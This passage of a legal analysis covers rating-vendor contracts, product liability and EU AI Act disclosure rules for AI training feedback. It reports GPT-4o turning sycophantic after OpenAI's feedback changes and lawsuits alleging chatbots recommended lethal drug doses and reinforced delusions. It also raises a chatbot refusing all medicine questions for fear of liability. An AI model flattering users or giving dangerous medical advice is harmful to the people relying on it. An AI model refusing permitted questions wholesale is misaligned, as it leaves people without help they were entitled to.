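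Appen's template lets a customer end the contract if one of the customer's direct competitors acquires or takes control of Appen. Google might have wanted such a clause in its contract with Scale, but Meta's non-voting minority stake might not have triggered it. A developer worried about minority stakes would need a lower trigger, such as any competitor acquiring more than 10% of the vendor.

### Audits and subcontractors

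Neither Appen's template nor Scale's standard agreement gives the buyer a right to audit. Scale does reserve the right to ask customers for information to check that they are following its rules.

Anthropic requires suppliers to keep "complete and accurate records" and to make reasonable efforts to cooperate with its checks on them. It can also examine their finished work at any time. But a vendor could keep thorough records of its invoices and none that would help trace bad ratings, so a useful contract would list the records the vendor must keep.

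Contracts also differ in whether the vendor needs permission to subcontract. The *Toloka Terms of Use* (2025), an earlier set of terms for business customers, allowed Toloka to subcontract any part of the job "without the need of Customer consent", so a company the buyer had never heard of could do the work. Anthropic's terms refer to subcontractors it has authorised, and they make the main supplier responsible for the "acts and omissions" of everyone involved.

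Anthropic also has "wellbeing standards" for crowd-work vendors. A vendor must meet the minimum expectations but need only "consider implementing" the best practices, so it could decide against them and still comply.

### Indemnities, caps and insurance

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from a stated kind of claim, usually one brought by an outsider. Anthropic's suppliers must cover claims arising from their negligence, copyright infringement or breach of warranty. They must also cover any rater's claim that Anthropic is the rater's employer. But a supplier doesn't have to pay for a claim to the extent that it arises from Anthropic's written instructions. If Anthropic told a vendor in writing to let historians rate medical answers, for example, the vendor could use that record to limit what it owes.

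Scale's standard terms mostly protect Scale instead. Scale covers the customer against claims that Scale's technology infringes American intellectual property. But the customer covers Scale against claims arising from the customer's use of the output, so if the warfarin patient's family sued Scale, the developer would have to pay for Scale's defence. The terms also forbid using the output in activities where its inaccuracy could cause "serious bodily injury or death". Read literally, that might rule out training any chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

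A liability cap limits the total one side can owe the other. Scale's cap is the customer's fees for the previous six months, and it applies even to indemnities and leaks of confidential information. Appen and Toloka use twelve months of fees, with a minimum of €100 at Toloka. Anthropic's cap is everything paid and payable under the agreement, but it doesn't apply to indemnities, fraud or breaches of confidentiality, privacy and security.

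A vendor can keep a promise to pay only if it has enough money or insurance. Anthropic requires at least $1 million of general liability insurance per incident and another $1 million of excess cover. Such policies mainly cover injuries and property damage. Anthropic's basic list of required insurance doesn't include cyber insurance or professional liability insurance, which covers faulty work, though a particular order can require more. A vendor could therefore meet the basic requirements without being insured against bad ratings.

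### A $2 million batch and a $20 million repair

Suppose a developer pays $2 million for medical ratings, accepts them after ten days and trains a model on them. Six months later, it discovers that 5% of the ratings are wrong and came from people without the promised pharmacy degrees. Retraining the model will cost $20 million. The contract caps liability at the fees paid, which total $2 million because the developer has placed no other orders with this vendor.

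If the developer proves that the vendor broke the contract, it can recover at most $2 million. It has to pay the other $18 million itself.

The developer may recover far less, because all these contracts exclude "consequential" losses. Broadly, these are losses that result from the buyer's particular circumstances, as opposed to the lower value of the work itself. The vendor would say that the cost of retraining is a consequential loss, since the vendor had no control over how the developer used the ratings. The developer would reply that the vendor knew what the ratings were for, so retraining was the obvious result of getting them wrong. If the vendor wins, the developer might get back only the price of the faulty ratings, which is $100,000 (5% of $2 million).

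| Terms | Position after six months | Likely recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at fees paid, no other limit | Developer can claim for retraining | $2 million |
| Same cap, retraining excluded as consequential | Developer can claim for the faulty ratings | $100,000 |
| Anthropic's standard terms | Warranty has no stated end date, but consequential losses are excluded | $100,000 to $2 million |
| Appen's template | 90-day warranty has expired | Nothing |
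| Scale's standard terms | No warranty, and losses from "data inaccuracy" are excluded | Nothing |
| Toloka's self-service terms | Only the sellers gave a warranty | Nothing from Toloka, perhaps small sums from sellers |

If the developer had found the fault on day 60, Appen would have had to redo the bad ratings or refund about $100,000. The developer would still have had to pay for retraining.

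Fraud could change these results. California law governs both Scale's and Appen's terms, and it generally doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud. A vendor that knowingly billed for pharmacists it didn't have could therefore owe much more than one that forgot to check. The developer would have to prove what the vendor knew, probably from the vendor's own records.

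The amount a developer can recover also depends on the type of failure. Under Anthropic's terms, a developer that lost $20 million because a vendor leaked its training plans could claim the full amount. A vendor on those terms could owe far more for a leak from an insecure server than for poor feedback from an unqualified rater.

A large client might do better to ask the vendor for help than to invoke the contract. A vendor that earns $40 million a year in profit from one developer would probably redo a $2 million batch for free to keep the business. A start-up that has placed a single order lacks that leverage and has to rely on its contract.

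### Files from past jobs

Contracts can also pass risk down to people who could never pay for it. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and the vendor Handshake were asking contractors to upload real work from their current and past jobs. Abdullahi (2026), relaying the report in *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, wrote that OpenAI wanted the original files, such as Word documents, spreadsheets, slides and code, along with the manager's or colleague's request behind each one. OpenAI planned to compare its models' work with people's. Contractors could also submit realistic invented examples.

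OpenAI told contractors to remove personal details, confidential data and unreleased plans before uploading anything, and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" for advice. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told Wired that this put "a lot of trust" in contractors to decide what was confidential, and exposed OpenAI to great risk.

Suppose a pharmacist wrote a hospital's plan for managing patients on warfarin, and uploads it after deleting every patient's name. Scrubbing the document, even with a tool built for it, doesn't give the pharmacist the right to share it. The hospital probably still owns the plan, since the pharmacist wrote it as part of the job, and a non-disclosure agreement may cover the whole document.

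On a help page for universities, Handshake says that its raters don't transfer ownership of earlier work to it or to the AI labs, but that raters who cite original works in their prompts grant a free licence to use them in training. A pharmacist working as a rater can't, however, license a document that belongs to a hospital. Handshake's website *Terms of Service* require people to affirm that whatever they submit is "non-confidential for all purposes", though those terms may not govern files uploaded for a project.

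A vendor can pass this kind of risk on to its raters, as Toloka does in its contract with them. A rater must guarantee that they are the "sole right-holder" in the work and must cover Toloka's losses if someone claims otherwise. The "Limitation of Liability" section contains no limit and repeats the confidentiality clauses above it word for word, apparently by mistake.

If Handshake used similar terms and the hospital won $500,000 from OpenAI, OpenAI could try to recover the money from Handshake, which could try to recover it from the pharmacist. At Handshake's top rate of $125 an hour, the pharmacist would have to work 4,000 hours to earn that much. In practice, Handshake or OpenAI would have to absorb most of the loss, but the claim could bankrupt the pharmacist first.

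Anthropic's terms, as written, handle this better. A supplier may not give Anthropic anyone else's confidential information or intellectual property without written consent from both the owner and Anthropic. If OpenAI had applied that rule, the pharmacist would have needed the hospital's permission before uploading the plan. Many employers would have refused, and the project would have had fewer files.

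According to Wired, OpenAI had considered acquiring data from companies that had shut down, but dropped the idea over concerns about whether the personal information could be fully removed. For the Handshake project, it left individual contractors to remove personal information themselves.

### Who should repair faulty data

Appen's promise to redo bad work is a basic repair clause, but it covers only the ratings and lasts 90 days. A better clause would assign responsibility for the repair according to the cause. If raters ignored the guidelines or lacked the promised qualifications, the vendor would replace the ratings and pay a set share of the retraining. If raters correctly followed guidelines the developer had approved, the developer would pay.

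This depends on records that last as long as the duty to repair. Handshake's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy* requires raters to keep their drafts and notes for at least 90 days after delivery. In the $2 million example, a rater could have deleted these records three months before the developer noticed anything wrong.

In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) propose documenting the whole supply chain for AI hiring tools in detail and auditing the complete system. They doubt that any one company's records would be enough. A tool that reads CVs may be unbiased by itself but contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with another company's ranking software. Similarly, a batch of ratings that slightly favours short answers may do harm only when a second vendor's batch does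 the same. A repair clause would need a default for these cases, such as splitting the cost equally.

Vendors object to greater liability mainly because of cost. Appen's template states that the limits on its liability are "reflected in the pricing", so a buyer who wants more protection should expect to pay for it. A vendor also can't control the size of the loss. Only the developer knows whether a $2 million batch will go into a model that costs $20 million to retrain or one that costs $200 million.

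A higher cap could solve much of that problem without making the vendor's risk unlimited. Suppose 5% of such batches have a serious fault, and the vendor could reduce that to 1% by spending $150,000 per batch on checking degrees and rechecking work. If the vendor's liability for each faulty batch is $2 million, the checks save it an average of $80,000 per batch, which is less than they cost. If the cap is $6 million and covers retraining, they save it an average of $240,000, which is more than they cost.

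The vendor's expected costs, including the checks, would rise from $100,000 to $210,000 per batch, while the developer's expected losses after compensation would fall from $900,000 to $140,000. The developer could pay the vendor's extra $110,000 and still be much better off. These figures are invented, and they assume that the developer can detect and prove every serious fault. If it could prove only half of them, the checks would save the vendor just $120,000 in expected compensation, less than they cost, and the vendor would again skip them. A small vendor might also be unable to pay $6 million, so the developer would then need to require insurance that covers faulty work.

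Secrecy is harder to overcome. Vendors don't want clients to see their methods or the names of their other customers. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a similar obstacle in New York City, where employers must commission bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the tools' makers can refuse to take part, citing trade secrets. In one study, only 5% of employers had posted the required reports.

Developers might also have to reveal secrets to prove that bad ratings made retraining necessary, such as what else they trained on, how the model performed in tests and what their computing cost. Many would rather lose $2 million than give this information to a vendor that may also work for their competitors.

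The developer and vendor could let an independent expert see both companies' records and report only who was at fault. Scale's standard terms already send most disputes to a single private arbitrator in San Francisco. Handling disputes this way protects both companies' secrets, but another developer about to buy ratings from the same raters wouldn't hear about the fault.

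## When a badly trained model hurts someone: product liability and negligence

A patient harmed by following a chatbot's bad advice never signed the developer's contract with its vendor, so the contract's caps and indemnities don't limit what the patient can claim. The patient has to rely on tort law. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product under product liability even if it took care, while a company must pay for negligence only if reasonable care would have prevented the harm.

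### A weekly drug taken every day

People with rheumatoid arthritis usually take the drug methotrexate once a week. Taking the same dose every day can kill them.

Suppose a developer hires a vendor to have licensed pharmacists rate medical answers. The vendor falls behind and gives the work to people with no medical training. They compare two answers about methotrexate, one recommending 10 milligrams once a week and the other 10 milligrams every morning. A daily tablet sounds normal to a layperson, so most of them pick the daily dose, which is dangerous. The developer trains its chatbot on these ratings and releases it in January 2027. Anna, who has arthritis, asks the chatbot how to take her methotrexate, follows its advice to take it every morning, and spends a month in intensive care.

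### What the developer owes Anna in Europe

If Anna lives in Lyon, she can use the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still governs older products. An older chatbot could come under the new rules if its developer substantially modifies it, because the modified version then counts as a new product.

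Under the new directive, software is a product even when people use it over the internet, and a company that provides an AI system is its manufacturer. Anna has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. She doesn't have to prove carelessness, so showing that it had asked the vendor for pharmacists and trusted the vendor wouldn't help the developer.

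A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, taking into account how people can be expected to use it. Developers can expect people to ask their models about medicines. A disclaimer telling users to consult a doctor wouldn't be enough, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If the developer corrects an answer in the next version, the correction alone doesn't prove that the old version was defective.

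The developer might argue that the daily dose was information, not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court ruled that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

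The comparison with a chatbot is weak because the directive expressly covers AI systems, and its preamble makes manufacturers responsible when they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The developer's own training process also produced the daily dose, whereas the newspaper printed a columnist's mistake. But courts have yet to apply the new rules to a chatbot, and the developer would probably make the comparison anyway.

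### How Anna could prove it

Once Anna has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a saved chat and her hospital records, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The developer may have to compile a new document, such as a table of every methotrexate rating and the vendor that supplied it. The court must keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose required evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.

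This duty applies to defendants. The directive leaves evidence held by anyone else to national law, so Anna might sue the vendor partly to obtain its records of raters' qualifications.

The court will presume causation if the chatbot was defective and Anna's injury is typical of that defect. Bone marrow damage is typical of taking methotrexate daily. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

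Anna also doesn't have to trace the answer to a particular rating. For her claim against the developer, it is enough that its chatbot gave her a dangerous dose. Tracing the fault to a vendor matters only if she also sues the vendor, or if the two companies dispute who should pay.

The developer could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. That defence would fail here, since any pharmacist could have spotted the mistake. Showing that a saboteur had corrupted the ratings wouldn't help either, because a third party's conduct doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability for a defective product. Anna's own fault can reduce it, so the developer would certainly bring it up if the label on her tablets said "once a week".

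### Are ratings a component of the chatbot?

The vendor is liable to Anna under the directive only if it made a defective component, the developer integrated that component into the chatbot, and the component made the chatbot defective. A component can be any tangible or intangible item, a raw material or a "related service". The directive doesn't mention training data, so a court would have to decide whether ratings count as a component.

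A vendor's ratings are hard to describe as a related service, meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. One example in the directive is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system, which can't route drivers around a traffic jam without it. But a chatbot already trained on a vendor's ratings would keep working if the vendor closed.

The argument that ratings are an intangible component is stronger, because the developer deliberately uses them to shape the chatbot's behaviour. The rule that information isn't a product may not defeat this argument, since traffic data is also information. The preamble requires a component to be a product in its own right when someone adds it outside the manufacturer's control, which suggests that other components need not be.

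A component must be "integrated into, or inter-connected with" the product, and ratings may not meet that test. They go into the reward model, but the developer releases only the main model. Ratings may therefore be more like a gauge that a factory uses to check brake discs, which isn't part of any car even though a faulty one can lead to dangerous cars. Training environments raise the same problem. They are products because they are software, but the developer doesn't build them into the chatbot it releases.

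A court could decide either way, but the narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of "integrated" slightly better. That reading would leave Anna with no claim against the vendor under the directive. This matters little to her if the developer can pay, because the developer owes her full compensation either way.

Whether ratings count as a component matters much more to the vendor. If they do, Anna can claim the full amount from either the developer or the vendor. The vendor can escape liability by proving that the chatbot's design or the developer's instructions caused the defect. That defence might work for a vendor whose client had forbidden raters to skip medical questions, but it would not work for one that had broken its promise to use pharmacists.

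Whichever company pays Anna can try to recover some of the money from the other under national law. The directive bars contracts from limiting what an injured person can claim, but not from limiting claims between companies. If the developer pays Anna €1.5 million and the vendor's contract caps its liability at €400,000, the developer bears at least €1.1 million, even though the vendor broke its promise. A small software company can also agree with the developer that it won't have to reimburse the developer for a defective component. A start-up that sells training environments might want such a clause in case a court treats the environments as components.

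If the directive doesn't cover ratings, Anna can still sue the vendor for carelessness under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, partly by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Anna would therefore have to prove under ordinary French rules that the vendor was at fault and that this fault affected the chatbot.

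### Is a chatbot a product in America?

If Anna lives in California, the two sides would probably first argue over whether the chatbot is a product, because American product liability doesn't cover services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in court filings (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). In October 2026, it told a federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, as part of its defense against suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

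The best-known ruling comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother whose teenage son died by suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge accepted that the chatbot was a product, but only at that early stage of the case and only for claims about the app's design, not about the ideas it expressed. Lawyers disagree about what the ruling decided. The National Law Review describes it as a finding that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that question remained open. The parties settled before trial.

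The distinction between design and ideas could hurt Anna's case, because a wrong dose looks like a wrong idea. In 1991 a federal appeals court applying California law heard a case brought by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. It ruled that the book's contents weren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had called products, and compared the charts to a compass. Anna would argue that a chatbot is more like a chart, since people ask it for a specific instruction and act on it.

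She would also focus on design. The developer could have had pharmacists test the chatbot, or made it refer questions about doses to a pharmacist. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed a child regardless of the content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026). Anna can't argue that content was irrelevant to her injury. But Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's posts, probably wouldn't help the developer much, because its own model wrote the answer.

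If the chatbot is a product, Anna can prove a design defect in two ways under California law. She can show that it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Or she can show that its design caused her injury, in which case the developer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under either test, blaming the vendor won't protect the developer. In a 1964 case against Ford, California's Supreme Court wrote that the maker of a finished product can't escape liability by tracing a defect to a part someone else supplied.

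### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The lawsuits over OpenAI's GPT-4o involve a fault that apparently began with the developer. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model, found it had become sycophantic, or too agreeable, and withdrew the update within days. That May, OpenAI traced the problem to its own training choices. It had begun rewarding answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and it believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had sensed something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its other tests looked good.

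OpenAI couldn't easily blame a vendor for that update, because the misleading feedback came from ordinary users and OpenAI decided how much weight to give it.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed after the suicide of Alice Carrier, alleges that OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o sycophantic to keep users engaged. OpenAI's account describes a mistake in one short-lived update, so it doesn't prove that allegation. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, which concerns another suicide, brings claims against OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors, but not against any vendor.

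The case closest to Anna's is that of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died in May 2025 after combining alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. An earlier version of ChatGPT had refused to advise him on drugs, but his parents allege that GPT-4o recommended doses to him in the style of a doctor, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot suggested 0.25 to 0.5 milligrams of Xanax for nausea from kratom without warning that the combination could kill him, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

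OpenAI replied that the version Nelson used is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. His mother told CBS News, in *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, that OpenAI had removed programming that could have stopped the conversation. His parents also blame rushed safety testing. None of these reports links the advice to a vendor's ratings, though OpenAI's internal records might show who rated similar answers.

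Others have since sued over medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. Their suit, the one brought by Nelson's parents, and the one in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* all allege that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence.

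The known rulings in the GPT-4o cases are procedural. In February 2026 a California court brought twelve of the cases together before one judge. In April a federal judge let another suit proceed alongside a related state case. The federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge found the two cases raise different questions, because encouraging someone to harm another person differs from encouraging self-harm.

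By July there were about two dozen state cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

State governments have sued too. Eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14, after Florida filed one in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly allege unfounded claims of safety, and that the alleged harms include dangerous medical advice. A state that sues over a developer's promises to the public has less need to prove who rated which answer during training.

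### When a contractor was careless

If the court decides that the chatbot is a service, Anna has to prove negligence. The developer can then invoke an old rule of American law that a company is usually not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, because the company doesn't control how the contractor works.

The vendor could try to use the same rule, since it often calls its raters independent contractors. If both companies succeeded, Anna's only remaining claim would be against a rater paid $25 an hour.

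One important exception to the rule is that the developer is liable for its own negligence in choosing, instructing or supervising the vendor. A developer that checked a sample of pharmacists' licences and planted its own gold tasks would have a good defence. One that paid too little to attract pharmacists, or ignored complaints from raters, would struggle to defend itself.

Such a developer might reply that it couldn't have foreseen the chatbot's mistake. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system reached its output. That is a serious obstacle for some negligence claims, but less so for Anna's, because the developer only needed to foresee that a patient could get hurt if unqualified people approved medical answers, not the exact sentence about methotrexate. The risk was also public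 knowledge after Inc. reported in 2025 that nobody had checked some Scale raters' degrees.

Some duties are non-delegable, meaning a company can hire someone else to do the work but stays responsible if it goes wrong. In 1968 California's Supreme Court held a driver liable for an accident caused by a mechanic's faulty brake repair, even though the driver had no reason to suspect a problem. The court reasoned that the duty to keep brakes safe was too important to hand over to a contractor. Anna could argue that the duty to check medical advice given to millions of people is too important to hand over as well. A court would have to extend the principle to agree, and the developer would reply that the brake ruling relied on a specific traffic law.

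The choice between product liability and negligence also affects how much Anna can collect. In a California negligence case, each defendant can be liable for all the economic losses, but only for its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose Anna has $1 million in medical bills and lost earnings and $2 million in pain and suffering, and a jury finds the developer 60% at fault and the vendor 40%. She can collect $2.2 million from the developer, but has to get the remaining $800,000 from the vendor. If the vendor is bankrupt, she loses that money. If the chatbot is a defective product or the duty is non-delegable, the developer can be liable for all $3 million.

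### What the vendor owes Anna

The vendor could be liable to Anna even though it never dealt with her. Under American law, a company that takes on a service for a client can owe a duty of care to outsiders whose safety depends on that service, especially if the client relied on it. A vendor that sells pharmacists' judgments on medical answers can foresee that a bad judgment might hurt a patient. Anna would still have to show that the vendor's ratings probably contributed to the answer, which could be difficult if the developer used several vendors.

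If ratings count as a product, the vendor could try the component-supplier defence. A company that supplies a sound component isn't liable just because another company designed a dangerous product around it. The defence fails if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration caused the defect. Laypeople's ratings sold as pharmacists' ratings would be defective. A vendor that spent months adjusting a training environment to one developer's model might have taken a substantial part in the integration.

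The *Garcia* case shows that a supplier can face claims over another company's product. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* reported that the judge also let claims proceed against Google. One theory was that Google had helped integrate its technology into Character.AI's product. That technology is much closer to an ordinary component than a batch of ratings is.

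Depending on how the ratings went wrong, the vendor's position would be roughly as follows.

| What went wrong | EU directive, if ratings are a component | California, if ratings are a service |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor used laypeople instead of pharmacists | Liable to Anna | Probably negligent, if it owed her a duty of care |
| Raters correctly followed the developer's bad guideline | Can blame the developer's instructions | Probably not negligent, unless it knew of the danger |
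| Raters fooled the vendor with forged licences | Liable even if it was careful | Liable only if reasonable checks would have caught them |

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Nelson's parents cite the law in their complaint, though he died before it took effect. AB 316 doesn't prevent a developer from arguing that another company shares the fault, so Anna's developer could still argue that the vendor was partly responsible.

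Federal legislation could settle whether a chatbot is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. In autumn 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators were mainly concerned about misuse and rogue agents, not medical advice.

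### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. When a chatbot gives bad medical advice, that party is usually the developer, because it can test the finished chatbot.

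Suppose pharmacists charge $20 per answer to check 3,000 of a chatbot's answers about medicines, or $60,000 for each release. Without the check, there is a 10% chance that the chatbot will cause $5 million of harm, an expected loss of $500,000. If the check catches 80% of the dangerous mistakes, it reduces the expected loss by $400,000, so a developer that has to pay for the harm will run it.

Checking the raters' qualifications could cost more than the developer's test and achieve less. If six vendors each check 1,000 raters at $100 per person, the total is $600,000. These checks wouldn't catch a bad guideline or a flaw like the one in GPT-4o, but the developer's test could. The vendors can't run that test before release because they don't have the finished model.

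The argument is weaker when the mistakes are rare. There are more than 1.1 million possible pairs among 1,500 medicines, so testing 3,000 pairs would cover less than 0.3% of them. The developer can test the most common and dangerous combinations, but for the rest it depends heavily on the raters' expertise. Careful recruitment by the vendor may then be the cheapest protection.

It is weaker still when the vendor knows something the developer doesn't. Suppose the vendor discovers that 40 of its pharmacists have forged licences, and delivers their ratings anyway. The vendor could have prevented the harm with one email to the developer, who would otherwise have had to recheck every licence to find out. If the developer bears the whole loss, the vendor has too little reason to warn it.

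Instead of the vendor compensating Anna directly, the developer could pay her in full and then recover the money from the vendor, with no cap if the vendor hid what it knew. Anna wouldn't have to investigate two companies while recovering from a month in intensive care, and the vendor would still be liable for its silence. This is close to joint liability under the directive, except that the directive doesn't override caps between companies and may not cover ratings at all.

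Developers also object that strict liability would make them pay for the patients they harm without earning them more for those they help. According to an OpenAI report cited by CNA, 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. A developer facing large claims might make its chatbot refuse all questions about medicines, which would leave some people to guess. That risk is a reason for courts to consider a chatbot's benefits when they decide whether it is defective, as they can in California, though it hardly justifies excusing a developer that could have avoided the mistake by paying a pharmacist $20.

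If the vendor goes bankrupt, either the developer or Anna has to bear the vendor's share. The developer may not have known about the forged licences either, but unlike Anna, it chose the vendor and could have required the vendor to carry insurance for faulty work.

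## What regulators and the public can see: the EU AI Act, American state laws and the transparency index

A lawsuit like Anna's begins only after someone has been hurt. If officials, researchers or journalists could see how raters had judged a chatbot's medical answers, they might notice bad ratings before the chatbot was released. Laws in Europe and the United States now require developers to document or publish information about their training data. Most of these laws would reveal that a developer had bought human feedback, but not whether the feedback was any good.

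### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The Act's most detailed requirements are for high-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit.

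Suppose a company in Lyon sells software for ranking job applicants. It pays a vendor to have experienced recruiters rate the software's judgments, but the vendor gives the work to students without telling the company. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the company to manage its training data properly, including the labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company must also describe its labelling procedures in technical documents that regulators can demand. But the company believes experienced recruiters did the rating, so an official would read that in the documents.

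Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. Recital 88, in the Act's preamble, mentions suppliers who contribute to training a model, so the article probably covers a vendor of ratings. The company could use it to insist on seeing the raters' qualifications, which neither Scale's nor Appen's standard terms let a buyer inspect. But the article doesn't list the records a vendor must provide, and recital 88 also protects the vendor's trade secrets.

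In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to add Article 25(4) to the duties that carry fines, according to the new text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These new fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They apply to "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as those who make, import, distribute or use AI systems or represent their makers. A vendor that only sells ratings is none of these, so a regulator could probably fine the Lyon company for a missing agreement but not the vendor that refused to sign one.

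The same amendments delayed all these duties. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. A system put on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its maker substantially modifies it afterward, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Lyon company could therefore launch its software in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without documenting who rated its judgments.

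### The gap for general-purpose models

Vendors such as Mercor sell mostly to companies that make general-purpose models. A model like Claude isn't a high-risk system in itself, so Article 25(4) doesn't require a written agreement between Anthropic and Surge. If the Lyon company builds its software on Claude, it needs an agreement with Anthropic, which supplies the model, but apparently not with Surge, whose ratings helped shape the model. The developer of the chatbot that told Anna to take methotrexate every day also wouldn't need a written agreement with its feedback vendor if it had released the chatbot as a general assistant.

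A related rule covers companies that turn somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original maker must give them documentation and tell them about known failures, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Even when this duty applies, the maker can't report a fault in its ratings that it never looked for.

Article 53, in force since August 2025, requires makers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested a model and to give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Annex XI lists the required contents, including where the data came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how it looked for unsuitable sources. The list doesn't mention labelling, although the equivalent list for high-risk systems does.

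The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, partly fills the gap. On its documentation form, developers describe the methods and resources they used to annotate data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole code. xAI signed part of it. Meta did not sign it but still has to comply with the Act.

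Google could complete that form truthfully by writing that trained raters had judged Gemini's answers against written guidelines. An official reading it wouldn't learn that Google had reportedly stopped raters from skipping questions outside their expertise. To find that out, the official would have to ask for the guidelines, including the old versions.

The AI Office supervises both general-purpose models and the systems that a developer builds on its own model (Council of the EU, 2026), so both GPT and ChatGPT fall under it. The 2026 amendments let it order a company to keep relevant data, question staff during an inspection and appoint independent auditors. But its inspectors can enter only the EU premises of the company under investigation. They could visit Google's offices in Dublin, for example, but not a vendor's offices in San Francisco or Nairobi.

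These powers exist to enforce the Act, which does not require the ratings behind a general chatbot to be accurate. The AI Office could therefore punish a developer more easily for lying about its ratings than for buying inaccurate ones.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, organised by broad kinds of source. Wan and colleagues expect these summaries to make training data less opaque, though one of them helped write the Code of Practice. Readers would learn little from even a good summary about how raters judged the model's answers.

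### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets. It covers fine-tuning, so developers must include post-training data. They must disclose the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they bought or licensed them, whether the datasets contain personal information, and the types of labels used.

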